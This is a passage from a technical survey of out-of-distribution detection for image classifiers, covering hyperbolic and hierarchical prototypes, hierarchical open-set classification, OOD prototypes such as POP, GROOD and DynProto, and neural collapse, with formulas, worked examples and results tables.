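Another way to get the right order is to compute it before training. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) places the classes so that the distances between them match those in the hierarchy. In the CIFAR-100 tree, lamp is two steps from clock because they share a superclass, and four steps from leopard because the path goes through the root.

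Trees are hard to draw faithfully in ordinary space because the number of nodes multiplies at each level, while the available room grows slowly. Hyperbolic space has room for far more branches because the circumference of a circle of radius $r$ is $2\pi \sinh r$, which grows exponentially, rather than the $2\pi r$ of a flat plane. At a radius of 5, the circumference is about 466 in the hyperbolic plane and 31 in the flat one.

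The method uses the Poincaré ball, which represents hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points is

$$d(x,y) = \cosh^{-1}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\,\lVert x-y \rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x \rVert^2)(1-\lVert y \rVert^2)}\right)$$

Distances grow without limit toward the edge. Two points that lie 0.9 from the centre in perpendicular directions are 5.2 apart, and the path between them through the centre is 5.9 long. This detour is only 13% longer than the direct path, compared with 41% in flat space. This resembles a tree, in which the only path between two branches runs through their common ancestor.

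The positions come from two losses. The distortion loss penalises the relative difference between the hyperbolic distance of two nodes and their distance $d_T$ in the tree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{d} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\lvert d(p_i,p_j) - d_T(i,j) \rvert}{d_T(i,j)}$$

The printed formula omits the absolute value, without which minimising the loss would pull all the nodes together. The norm loss keeps all nodes on the same level equally far from the centre. Without the norm loss, small branches of an uneven tree drift inward, toward where unfamiliar inputs tend to land. For CIFAR-100, the resulting distances differ from those in the tree by an average of 2.6%, so unrelated classes are about twice as far apart as related ones.

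The prototypes then stay fixed, as in Zou and colleagues' method, and the network learns to map each image close to the prototype of its class. An image at the centre is equally far from all classes and gets a nearly equal probability for each. Kasarla and colleagues found that most unfamiliar images land closer to the centre than familiar ones.

### What hyperbolic prototypes gain

Kasarla and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary classifier under 13 existing scores, excluding the Mahalanobis score because it assumes Euclidean embeddings. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, their network had a lower FPR95 under all 13. With the largest softmax probability as the score, for example, FPR95 was 58.2% for the ordinary classifier and 49.5% for their network.

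The gains are much less consistent on near-OOD inputs, where a hierarchy should help most. AUROC on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet rose for eight scores and fell for five. The ordinary classifier's best result was 79.1%, slightly above the hyperbolic classifier's 78.8%. In a comparison using kNN, near-OOD AUROC was 78.5% for hyperbolic prototypes, 79.0% for PALM and 75.4% for CIDER.

Results were better in two other tests. With ImageNet-100, whose tree has six levels, near-OOD AUROC rose for nine of 12 scores, and the best result improved from 84.6% to 87.9%. The researchers also trained networks on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other half as unknown classes, many of which were related to known ones. AUROC rose from 77.8% to 82.6%. When the network assigned an unknown image to a known class, that class was also closer to the true one in the hierarchy.

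It is unclear how much of this comes from representing the tree accurately. An older method, Poincaré Embeddings, distorted the distances in the CIFAR-100 tree by 71% on average, yet its AUROC under the softmax score was 83.5%, compared with 82.4% for the balanced version. Poincaré Embeddings had 12 points lower classification accuracy, so accurate placement seems to help classify inputs from known classes more than it helps reject inputs from unknown ones.

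The results also depend heavily on curvature, which sets how quickly space expands. At the chosen value of 1, FPR95 is 49.5%. At 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2, it is between 73% and 85%, much worse than the ordinary classifier. If the approach suited trees in general, a small change in curvature should not make it fail so badly.

*What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (Shi, 2026) separated the effect of hyperbolic space from that of the training loss when retrieving pictures of related bird species. Changing the loss raised mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.041 to 0.049. Switching from Euclidean to hyperbolic distance changed it by between −0.001 and 0.010, and an almost flat space did as well as a curved one. These are retrieval results on two bird datasets, but they suggest that a Euclidean method with a good hierarchical loss could achieve much of the same effect as a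 hyperbolic one.

### Superclasses with prototypes of their own

Prototypes can also represent superclasses. *Hyp2Former* (Lu, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way in a system that outlines every object in a scene, including objects of unknown classes. Each known class has a trained prototype in hyperbolic space, and each superclass's prototype is the hyperbolic average of its members' prototypes. Training pulls an object toward the prototype of its class and, less strongly, toward the prototypes of all the superclasses that contain it.

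At test time, the system finds the nearest prototype for each outlined region that it can't confidently assign to a known class. It keeps a region only if that prototype belongs to the "object" part of the tree rather than the background. A region gets a higher score if its nearest prototype represents a group such as "animal" instead of a single class, and if that prototype is clearly closer than the next. On images of unexpected obstacles on roads, the system scored 12.2 on panoptic quality, compared with 11.2 for the best earlier method. Panoptic quality measures how well a system finds objects and how accurately it outlines them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

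### Placing an unknown input in the tree

ProHOC assigns an unknown input to a group without using prototypes. It adds a "none of these" option to every group in the tree and trains a separate ordinary classifier for each level. The superclass classifier learns features shared by all large carnivores, while the class classifier learns what distinguishes a leopard from a tiger. An unknown big cat should therefore get a confident prediction from the superclass classifier and an uncertain one from the class classifier.

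For a group $g$, let $p_y$ be the probability that the lower-level classifier gives to member $y$, and let $H(g)$ be the entropy of these probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. ProHOC computes

$$s(g) = H(g) + 1 - \sum_{y \in g} p_y, \qquad P(\text{none} \mid g) = \frac{s(g)}{s(g) + \sum_{y \in g} p_y}$$

"None of these" becomes more likely when the class-level network spreads probability more evenly across the group's members or assigns more of it outside the group. Suppose the input is a jaguar and the network assigns 35% each to leopard and tiger, 10% to lion and 20% to classes outside the large carnivores. The entropy is 0.98, so $s(g)$ is 1.18 and the probability of "none of these" is 60%. If the superclass-level network assigns 90% to large carnivores, the system assigns 54% to an unknown large carnivore and 16% each to leopard and tiger.

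ProHOC chooses the node in the tree with the smallest expected number of steps to the correct node, rather than simply the most probable node. It therefore predicts a specific class only if that class has at least half the total probability, and otherwise predicts a group.

Wallin and colleagues removed some classes from three datasets and tested whether ProHOC assigned the removed classes to the right groups. The table compares ProHOC with an ordinary classifier, which always predicts a known class.

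| Dataset | Known classes correct, ordinary | Known classes correct, ProHOC | Unknown classes in exact group, ProHOC | Steps from correct group, ordinary | Steps from correct group, ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 79.7% | 62.5% | 30.3% | 2.12 | 1.45 |
| iNaturalist19 (species) | 72.4% | 57.7% | 35.6% | 2.23 | 1.10 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 22.7% | 2.00 | 1.21 |

ProHOC finds the exact group for only about a quarter to a third of unknown inputs, though its answers are usually close. Accuracy on known classes drops by 7 to 17 points, mostly because ProHOC stops at a group above the correct class, such as calling a leopard a large carnivore. How serious this error is depends on the application.

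This approach also provides the three-way distinction without OOD training examples. It treats an input as familiar if it assigns it to a class, near-OOD if it assigns it to a group, and far-OOD if it assigns it to the root of the tree. In a version of the aircraft test that allowed answers at the root, ProHOC correctly assigned 78% to 94% of the images from three unrelated collections to the root. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) describes a system for classifying the style of monuments that makes similar distinctions in stages. It first filters out plainly unrelated inputs, then nearer ones, and finally unknown classes within the intended subject.

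Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, extend ProHOC to learn from unlabelled images that include unknown classes. They found that a network's confidence in a group-level prediction was a poor indicator of whether it was correct. Their system, SemiHOC, therefore labels an image only as belonging somewhere within a branch, rather than following the common technique of treating confident predictions as labels. The network can then learn about carnivores from an image of an unknown cat without the image being labelled as a known species.

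As training continues, the network becomes overconfident and starts assigning unknown images to branches that are too specific. Correct assignments to a branch mostly arrive in one early wave, so SemiHOC stops accepting new ones after that wave ends. On iNaturalist19, with 20 labelled images per class, its answers were on average 0.69 steps from the truth, compared with 0.71 for training with all the labels but no unlabelled images. On the ImageNet subset, SemiHOC did not match full labelling. The unlabelled images contained the same unknown classes as the test, so these results don't show how it would handle a class that appears for the first time.

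### When the hierarchy does not match the pictures

Except for ProHOC's final step, these methods all measure closeness in an embedding learned from images, and even ProHOC relies on visual features that members of a group share. But most hierarchies group classes by meaning. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) compared five measures of similarity based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, with five measures of visual similarity, and found the two kinds related but not interchangeable. CIFAR-100 groups dolphins with beavers as aquatic mammals and sharks with trout as fish, although a dolphin looks much more like a shark than like a beaver. It also counts foxes as medium-sized mammals and puts wolves in a different superclass. An image of a dog may fall between the two in the embedding, where a loss that separates superclasses would open a gap.

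Wallin and colleagues ran into this problem with their ImageNet data. The original tree grouped analogue and digital clocks as timepieces but put laptops nine steps from computer keyboards. They rearranged the tree by appearance, cut the number of groups from 234 to 66, and left out ten classes that did not fit anywhere, including umbrellas and hourglasses. Their results for this dataset were therefore obtained with a tree adapted to the method.

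Even then, results differed widely between groups. Unknown songbirds ended up 0.34 steps from the correct group on average, while unknown game equipment ended up 4.22 steps away. Songbirds share a body shape and differ in colour and pattern, which is what the method needs. Balls and other game equipment look very different from one another and often appear in cluttered scenes with people. In the aircraft data, the known de Havilland planes were small, so ProHOC did badly on a large passenger plane from the same manufacturer.

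Training with a wrong hierarchy can be worse than training with none. When Shi shuffled the bird taxonomy but kept the group sizes, the retrieval score for related species fell from 0.39 to 0.22, below the 0.31 from training on species labels alone. *SEAL* (2025), which sorts unlabelled images into known and new classes, reports a similar effect. Its accuracy on birds was 66% with the true groups, 51% when half the group labels were random and 30% when all of them were.

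The number of levels matters too. Lu, Mohan and colleagues got a panoptic quality of 11.3 for unknown objects with a four-level tree and 8.0 with a three-level tree, in which all objects shared one group. A five-level tree also did worse than the four-level one, because some of its groups had too few members to show what they had in common.

A system can instead derive the tree from data. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a method for recognising human activities, builds its hierarchy by repeatedly merging similar classes. A tree built this way from embeddings would put dolphins near sharks if their embeddings are close, which should suit a distance-based detector. But its groups may not have names, so the detector could match an input to a cluster of classes without being able to label it a vehicle or an animal.

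## Adding prototypes for the unfamiliar inputs

A class hierarchy still describes only the familiar inputs. Suppose an unusual lamp and a microphone stand both have a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the nearest lamp prototype. No threshold on that similarity can accept the lamp and reject the stand. Now suppose the detector also has an OOD prototype, a vector that represents unfamiliar inputs, and its similarity is 0.90 to the stand and 0.50 to the lamp. The detector can then separate the two inputs by comparing each one's similarity to the lamp prototype with its similarity to the OOD prototype. This comparison still needs a threshold, but the accepted region around a class no longer has a fixed radius and is smaller on the side where an OOD prototype lies.

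The hard part is placing these prototypes, because the unfamiliar inputs are unknown during training.

### Directions reserved in advance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) computes the prototype positions before training. Its method, POP, starts from a tree of the known classes and converts the distance $d$ between two classes in the tree into a target cosine similarity of $1/(d+1)$. A matrix decomposition then gives one vector per class with exactly these similarities, and these vectors form a frozen final layer. POP adds OOD prototypes by treating them as extra classes that are farther from every known class than any two known classes are from each other.

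In the paper's small example, deer and horse are at distance 1 from each other, ship is at distance 3 from both, and the OOD prototype is at distance 4 from all three. The deer vector therefore has a similarity of 0.5 to horse, 0.25 to ship and 0.2 to the OOD prototype. The angle between deer and the OOD prototype is only 3° larger than the angle between deer and ship.

No training image belongs to an OOD prototype. The loss uses these prototypes only as wrong answers, so training pushes known images away from them and leaves those directions empty. Training doesn't pull unfamiliar images into the empty directions, because the training data contains no such images.

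POP trains with what Gong and colleagues call the hierarchical similarity boundary loss. For an image with embedding $x$ and correct class $y$, it is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\beta(w_y \cdot x - m)}}{e^{\beta(w_y \cdot x - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot x}}, \qquad m = 1 - s_{\hat y y}$$

Here $w_j$ is the vector of class or OOD prototype $j$, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $s_{\hat y y}$ is the target similarity between the predicted class $\hat y$ and the correct class $y$. The penalty $m$ is 0 for a correct prediction, 0.5 for a deer mistaken for a horse and 0.75 for a deer mistaken for a ship. Suppose the deer image has a similarity of 0.6 to deer, 0.7 to the wrongly predicted class, 0.3 to the other class and 0.2 to the OOD prototype. With $\beta = 10$, the loss is 1.3 without a penalty, 6.0 if the wrong class is horse and 8.5 if it is ship.

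The distinction between mild and severe mistakes affects training less than these values suggest. The pull toward the correct class is proportional to 1 minus that class's probability. This difference is 0.74 without a penalty, 0.998 for the horse and 0.9998 for the ship. In this example, the loss strengthens the pull for every mistake, but barely more for severe mistakes than for mild ones.

At test time, POP multiplies the length of the embedding by the largest logit. It doesn't compare the image with the OOD prototypes, so they affect detection only through the embedding, as PALM's prototypes do.

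With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, POP averaged an FPR95 of 47.8% over six collections, against 54.1% for ViM, the best earlier method in the comparison. More than three quarters of that difference comes from handwritten digits and house numbers. POP wrongly accepted 67% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59% for the softmax baseline. Adding the OOD prototypes to a network that already used the new loss lowered the average FPR95 by 5.5 points. The arrangement of the known classes mattered more, since replacing the tree-based vectors with random orthogonal ones raised FPR95 to 63.1%.

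POP's settings also differ widely between datasets. Gong and colleagues used 2 OOD prototypes for CIFAR-10 and 60 for CIFAR-100, and using more than 2 on CIFAR-10 tended to make detection worse. Changing $\beta$ from 5 to 10 on CIFAR-100 raised FPR95 to 53.1%, which removed most of POP's advantage over ViM.

### One prototype made from mixed examples

*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo et al., 2023) adds a single OOD prototype to an ordinary trained classifier. It averages each training image's early-layer representation with the early-layer mean of the class that the network ranks second for that image, then passes the result through the remaining layers. These mixtures should land near the boundaries between classes, and their mean is the OOD prototype $p_o$.

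GROOD then applies a softmax to the negative distances from a test embedding $h$ to all the class means and to $p_o$. This gives a probability $p_{\text{ood}}(h)$ that the input belongs to the OOD prototype. The score uses the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the position of that prototype, which has a simple form:

$$g(h) = p_{\text{ood}}(h)\, \frac{h - p_o}{\lVert h - p_o \rVert}$$

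The vector $g(h)$ has the probability as its length and points from the OOD prototype $p_o$ toward the embedding. The score is the distance from $g(h)$ to the nearest training image's vector. Suppose a lamp is 2 from the lamp mean, 8 from the leopard mean and 6 from $p_o$. Its vector has a length of 0.02. An unfamiliar object at distances of 5, 7 and 5 has a vector of length 0.47. If all the training images have vectors as short as the lamp's, the object's vector is at least 0.45 from each of them, whatever its direction.

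Tests on CIFAR-10 show which part of the score matters. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Score | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the OOD prototype | 84.3 | 79.9 |
| Size of the gradient | 92.4 | 89.4 |
| Gradients for the class prototypes instead | 92.7 | 89.9 |
| Full GROOD score | 93.8 | 91.2 |

Distance to the OOD prototype works poorly because unfamiliar inputs are too scattered for one point to be close to them all. The size of the gradient mainly reflects $p_{\text{ood}}$, which compares that distance with the distances to the classes. This comparison provides most of the improvement. Adding the OOD prototype gains only about 1 point over gradients for the class prototypes.

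On CIFAR-100, GROOD's AUROC on far-OOD inputs was 84.4%, above kNN's 82.4%, but its 78.9% on near-OOD inputs was below the softmax baseline's 80.3%. When ElAraby and colleagues instead built the prototype from 100 real images from the unfamiliar dataset they tested on, AUROC rose to 94.8% on far-OOD inputs and 85.5% on near-OOD inputs. Real examples of the unfamiliar inputs therefore help much more than mixtures of familiar ones, but they become available only once the detector is in use.

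### Collecting prototypes while the detector runs

*DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects such examples from the test inputs. It relies on some unfamiliar inputs being easy to recognise, and uses these to help detect similar ones that the classifier accepts with high confidence. If the detector has already collected several microphone stands that the network labelled as lamps with low confidence, it can reject a later stand that the network labels as a lamp with high confidence.

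DynProto keeps a separate store, or cache, for each known class. It processes the test inputs in batches of 512:

1. The network computes an embedding and a predicted class for each input.
2. An input with a low familiarity score goes into the cache of its predicted class. A cache holds 30 embeddings, and a new one replaces the oldest.
3. The BIRCH algorithm divides each cache into clusters, and the mean of each cluster becomes an OOD prototype.
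4. DynProto scores inputs by comparing them with these prototypes and with the class means of the training images.

BIRCH adds each embedding to the closest existing cluster, or starts a new one if that would make the cluster too wide. It therefore needs a limit on cluster width but not a preset number of clusters. For example, the lamp cache, which holds unfamiliar inputs that resemble lamps, might contain sub-clusters of microphone stands and umbrellas, and each would get its own prototype.

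For the first five batches, the caches hold too little for DynProto to select new entries with its own score, so it uses an existing detector instead. The detector admits inputs that score below the lowest 5% of the training images. After that, DynProto uses its own score and sets a new cut-off for each batch by splitting the scores into two groups with as little variation within each group as possible.

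### The score and its blind spot

With $\mu_c$ for the class means and $q_j$ for the OOD prototypes, the score of an embedding $v$ is

$$S(v) = \frac{A}{A + K B}, \qquad A = \sum_{c} e^{\cos(v, \mu_c)/\tau}, \qquad B = \sum_{j} e^{\cos(v, q_j)/\tau}$$

A higher score means a more familiar input. $K$ is 5. With one class mean, one OOD prototype and $\tau = 0.1$, the lamp scores 0.60, as its similarity is 0.70 to the class mean and 0.50 to the OOD prototype. The stand, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.90, scores 0.03.

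Wu and colleagues report that the factor $K$ improves detection. Dividing through by $A$ gives $S = 1/(1 + K B/A)$, so if the prototypes are fixed, changing $K$ doesn't change how the inputs are ranked, and FPR95 and AUROC stay the same. $K$ can help only indirectly, by changing the cut-off and therefore the contents of the caches.

The score also shares a weakness with softmax confidence because it depends on relative rather than absolute closeness. A house number with a similarity of 0.30 to the class mean and 0.10 to the OOD prototype gets the same 0.60 as the lamp, although it is far from both. A new kind of unfamiliar input can therefore go undetected until the caches contain something like it. Wu and colleagues observed a short drop in performance when a new kind appeared.

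OOD prototypes also make it harder to set a threshold in advance, because a familiar input's score depends on them and they don't exist until the detector is running. An engineer can't simply score a set of familiar images beforehand and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them.

### What a vision-language model adds

DynProto works with ordinary image classifiers and with CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and text in a shared embedding space. The OOD prototypes in NegLabel, an earlier CLIP-based detector, are text embeddings of thousands of words unrelated to the known classes. These prototypes fail when the words don't describe the unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, NegLabel wrongly accepted 81% of house-number images, while DynProto, whose prototypes come from images, accepted 0.03%.

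The next table gives average FPR95 over six unfamiliar collections. The starting detector is the one that fills the caches during the first batches.

| Familiar data | Network | Starting detector alone | Best competitor | DynProto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 84.04% | 26.55% | 14.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 86.11% | 21.05% | 6.89% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.92% | 37.53% | 28.52% |
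| ImageNet | CLIP | 56.65% | 33.70% | 21.10% |

Most of the competitors never use unfamiliar test images, so the comparison favours DynProto. But DynProto also does much better than other detectors that learn from test inputs. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, *OODD* (2025), which keeps one queue of likely OOD embeddings for all classes, had an FPR95 of 43.67%. DynProto slows CLIP only slightly, from 453 to 429 images per second.

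Most of the gain comes from the caches, and only a little from the sub-clusters. On ImageNet with CLIP, the average FPR95 is about 22.6% when every cached embedding is its own prototype, 23.1% with one mean per cache, and 21.1% with BIRCH clusters. Clustering helps mainly on near-OOD inputs, where it lowers FPR95 from 48.1% to 44.3%. A Bayesian mixture model did slightly better than BIRCH, at 20.2%, but took about twice as long. Lu and colleagues suggested a similar approach for choosing the number of prototypes in PALM.

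### Do inputs mistaken for the same class look alike?

DynProto's caches are useful only if unfamiliar inputs with the same predicted label resemble one another. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first reported that they do. DCAC, DynProto's predecessor, also keeps a cache per class, but uses the stored inputs to lower the logits of similar test images instead of clustering those inputs into prototypes.

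To test the pattern, Wu and colleagues split the unfamiliar images assigned to each class into those the detector caught and those it missed. They then measured how similar the caught images were to the missed ones and to real members of the class. For most classes, the caught images were more similar to the missed ones, both with CLIP and with ResNet-50. A caught microphone stand, for example, is typically closer to a missed one than to a lamp.

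This supports using caught inputs to find missed ones, but it doesn't show that the predicted class matters. Unfamiliar images from one collection of scenes may resemble each other regardless of the class the model predicts. Comparing caught images with missed images assigned to other classes would show whether the predicted class matters.

### The order and mix of test inputs

The main experiments shuffle familiar and unfamiliar images together. Wu and colleagues also presented three unfamiliar collections one after another, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

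| Order of arrival | Textures | Places | SUN (scenes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN, Places, Textures | 21.33 | 18.31 | 5.25 | 14.96 |
| Textures, SUN, Places | 7.52 | 29.02 | 15.32 | 17.28 |
| Places, SUN, Textures | 21.24 | 13.37 | 8.14 | 14.25 |
| All mixed | 13.46 | 19.72 | 8.87 | 14.02 |

The averages vary little, but the error rate for Places more than doubles when it comes last instead of first, and the rate for Textures almost triples. SUN's error rate rises less after Places than after Textures, probably because SUN and Places both contain scenes and the cached prototypes still fit. Replacing the oldest embedding works better than replacing the most familiar-looking one, which gave averages of 23% to 25% for the three sequences.

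The share of unfamiliar inputs matters even more. Wu and colleagues varied this share using Textures as the unfamiliar data, and again reported FPR95 in percent.

| Familiar to unfamiliar inputs | 500:1 | 100:1 | 50:1 | 1:1 | 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 44.43 | 43.80 | 44.10 | 42.10 | 58.76 |
| DynProto | 67.00 | 29.20 | 15.90 | 5.82 | 4.10 |
| DynProto with added noise images | 39.00 | 25.42 | 14.03 | 6.12 | 4.34 |

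When unfamiliar inputs are rare, as they would be in many applications, DynProto performs worse than a detector with fixed word prototypes. Much of the extra error probably comes from familiar images that enter the caches. Wu and colleagues instead attribute it to the caches seeing too few kinds of unfamiliar input, but adding random noise images to the test inputs reduced error by 28 points at 500:1, even though such images contain no information about textures.

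### Familiar inputs in the cache

The cut-off rule makes such contamination likely because it splits every batch into two groups, even if nothing in the batch is unfamiliar. If four familiar images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, the split with the least variation within groups puts the last one alone, and DynProto caches it as unfamiliar. Noise images score so low that they form the second group themselves, which lowers the cut-off.

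Rare members of a class are the most likely to be mistaken for OOD inputs. Suppose adjustable lamps are uncommon and score lower than other lamps. Once a few of them are in the lamp cache, BIRCH can give them their own OOD prototype, which lowers the scores of later adjustable lamps so that they enter the cache too. Sub-clusters preserve this error, which a single mean for the whole cache would dilute.

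Wu and colleagues tested only mild contamination. They put 800 crops of familiar training images in the caches beforehand, which raised FPR95 from 21.1% to 22.5%. The caches for 1,000 classes can hold 30,000 embeddings, so the crops took up less than 3% of the space, and newer inputs could replace them. The test also doesn't show whether the detector rejects some kinds of familiar input more often than others.

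*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025), which deals with graphs instead of images, keeps a second store for familiar inputs that score close to the boundary. A stored adjustable lamp could help the next one be recognised as familiar. But which store an input enters still depends on its score, so a lamp that scores low enough would be stored with the unfamiliar inputs.

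### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Anyone who can submit inputs can influence the caches. Thirty distorted pictures of desk lamps, each still labelled a lamp but with a low score, would fill the lamp cache and could place OOD prototypes next to real desk lamps, causing the detector to start rejecting real ones. An attacker could also submit thirty irrelevant images to push the microphone stands out of the cache before sending another stand. Both attacks need few inputs because the caches are small, although later inputs would eventually replace the attacker's.

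DynProto's published experiments cover the order and mix of inputs but not deliberate attacks. The closest evidence comes from models that adapt their predictions to test data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that a small share of malicious inputs could significantly degrade such models, even when the attacker could not control their position in the sequence. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found effective attacks on a range of methods when the attacker could see the model's initial weights but not its later changes. DynProto leaves the network's weights unchanged, so an attack can't damage the embedding, but its caches depend on test inputs just as the adapted models do.

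## What the methods assume about classes

An adjustable lamp enters DynProto's cache of unfamiliar inputs because it lies too far from the average lamp. PALM, PID and APEX describe classes in more detail than a single average, but they also work only if classes have certain properties. The table lists the main assumptions and the step that relies on each.

| Assumption | Step that relies on it |
|---|---|
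| Sub-clusters are round and equally tight | The training losses use one concentration for all sub-clusters, and the detector uses one threshold |
| The sub-clusters of a class are about equally common | The assignment step gives every prototype an equal share of the images |
| Sub-clusters survive training | The assignment step needs separate groups to divide |
| Unfamiliar inputs land away from the known classes | Every distance score |
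| New members of a class resemble its training examples | The threshold, which depends on familiar images |
| Sub-clusters are kinds of object | Any explanation of a decision by its nearest prototype |

### Round clusters of equal tightness

A detector that thresholds cosine similarity accepts a circular region of the same radius around every prototype. If one sub-cluster has a radius of 5° and another has a radius of 20°, a threshold that accepts both in full must allow 20°. On an ordinary sphere, the accepted region around the tighter sub-cluster is then about 16 times as large as it needs to be. The Mahalanobis score in PALM and PID allows for stretched clusters, but it assumes the same stretch for every class.

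Ordinary training can produce clusters close to this description. *BootOOD* (2025) describes a network's classes after long training as near-spherical and balanced, with embeddings of similar length. Harder tasks fit the description less well. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance ranges from about 0.0001 for handwritten digits to more than 1 for a subset of ImageNet, and that the remaining spread differs from class to class.

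Yang, Kar and colleagues (*Beyond the Class Subspace*, 2026) found similar contrasts among eight collections that each cover a single domain, such as satellite images or tissue slides. Differences within classes made up at most 7% of the total variance in five of them, but 77% for photographs of waste and 90% for rocks. A single concentration is unlikely to suit all eight. This matters for PALM, whose FPR95 nearly doubled when Lu and colleagues halved or doubled its temperature.

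### Rare subtypes and rare classes

PALM gives each prototype of a class an equal share of the images, which makes it harder to represent rare subtypes. Suppose a class with two prototypes contains 90 desk lamps at 0° and 10 floor lamps at 80°. Each prototype must receive 50 images, so the one nearer the floor lamps gets all 10 of them plus 40 desk lamps. The average of these 50 images points to 13°, which is 67° from the floor lamps. With six prototypes, each receives about 17 images, and the average of 10 floor lamps and 7 desk lamps points to about 50°.

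A subtype can therefore have its own prototype only if it makes up at least $1/K$ of its class, where $K$ is the number of prototypes per class. With PALM's six prototypes, that is about 83 images per class in CIFAR-100. Soft weights and pruning make this limit approximate, but adding prototypes should help rare subtypes, even if common ones then have several each.

Whole classes can be rare too. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier work that found that when class sizes are very unequal, the classifier's weight vectors for the rare classes collapse together, much as colliding prototypes do. They expect scores based on logits to degrade first, but have not tested this. PALM's results on CIFAR-100 provide no evidence either way, because every class there has the same number of images.

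FPR95 can also hide a failure on rare inputs. Its threshold allows a detector to reject 500 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100. Each class has 100 test images, so the detector could reject every image from five classes without the failure showing in its FPR95. Reporting the rejection rate for each class would show it.

### Do sub-clusters survive training?

When training continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly, the features of each class tend to shrink toward a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The class means also spread out evenly, the classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with the class mean, and the classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean. *MahaVar* notes that these trends appear well before the collapse is complete.

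Researchers usually measure the shrinking by comparing variation within classes with variation between them:

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within a class, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions in which the class means differ. If the class means have a variance of 4 along one direction and embeddings scatter around them with a variance of 1, that direction adds 1/4 to the trace. A value of 0 means complete collapse, where the embeddings of ten classes occupy only 9 of ResNet-18's 512 dimensions.

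Complete collapse would leave nothing for sub-class prototypes to represent. Mathematical models in which each training embedding is a free variable predict complete collapse, because their best solution depends only on the labels. A real network computes its embeddings from images, so some differences between the images can remain in the embeddings.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for such traces by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it showed the usual signs of collapse. Within each pair, the embeddings still formed two groups that matched the original classes, and the groups remained visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

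They then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together, and split each pair into two clusters. A linear classifier trained on these clusters reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about as good as a network trained with all ten labels. (The researchers used the true labels only to match the clusters to class names.)

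Airplanes and dogs differ much more than two kinds of lamp do. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 instead, the network separated only some of the classes within each one. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When classes were grouped at random in fives, the classes within each group separated much better. A network thus preserves sub-clusters most clearly when the members of a class have little in common, which is not the case for most real classes.

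The result also depends on the network. ResNet and DenseNet kept the fine structure on CIFAR-10, but VGG, an older design, did not. The paper proves that a small network can keep two clusters with the same label apart, but the proof requires far more input dimensions than training examples. With the paper's sample settings, training on 1,000 examples would require inputs with more than two billion dimensions.

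Two groups found within a class are not necessarily useful for detection. In a nearly collapsed network, the distance between sub-clusters is tiny compared with the distance between classes, so an unfamiliar input would rarely land between them. t-SNE distorts distances, so clusters found with it do not show how wide the gap is. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also point out that collapse is often weaker on test images than on training images, so a threshold strict enough to flag inputs in the gap could reject many familiar test images.

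### Training for more or less collapse

Harun and colleagues, who linked tighter classes with better detection when they compared the layers of a network, also built a network that controls collapse. Its main part, the encoder, has an extra loss that keeps embeddings apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length one. The loss grows without limit as two embeddings in a batch approach each other, so a class can't shrink to a point. A second part, the projector, encourages collapse. Its two layers have frozen weights, whose vectors have the evenly spaced arrangement that collapse would produce.

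With a VGG17 network trained on ImageNet-100, FPR95 averaged 65.1% over eight unfamiliar datasets when the detector used the projector and 87.6% when it used the encoder, compared with 94.9% for an ordinary VGG17. The encoder was better for learning new classes, with an error rate of 42% against 66% for the projector. The detector used the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, so these results don't directly test distance to prototypes.

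They also tested other versions of the projector. A lower NC₁ means stronger collapse.

| Projector | NC₁ | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Two frozen layers (default) | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Trained instead of frozen | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Without scaling the output to length one | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Wider layers | 0.320 | 69.7% |

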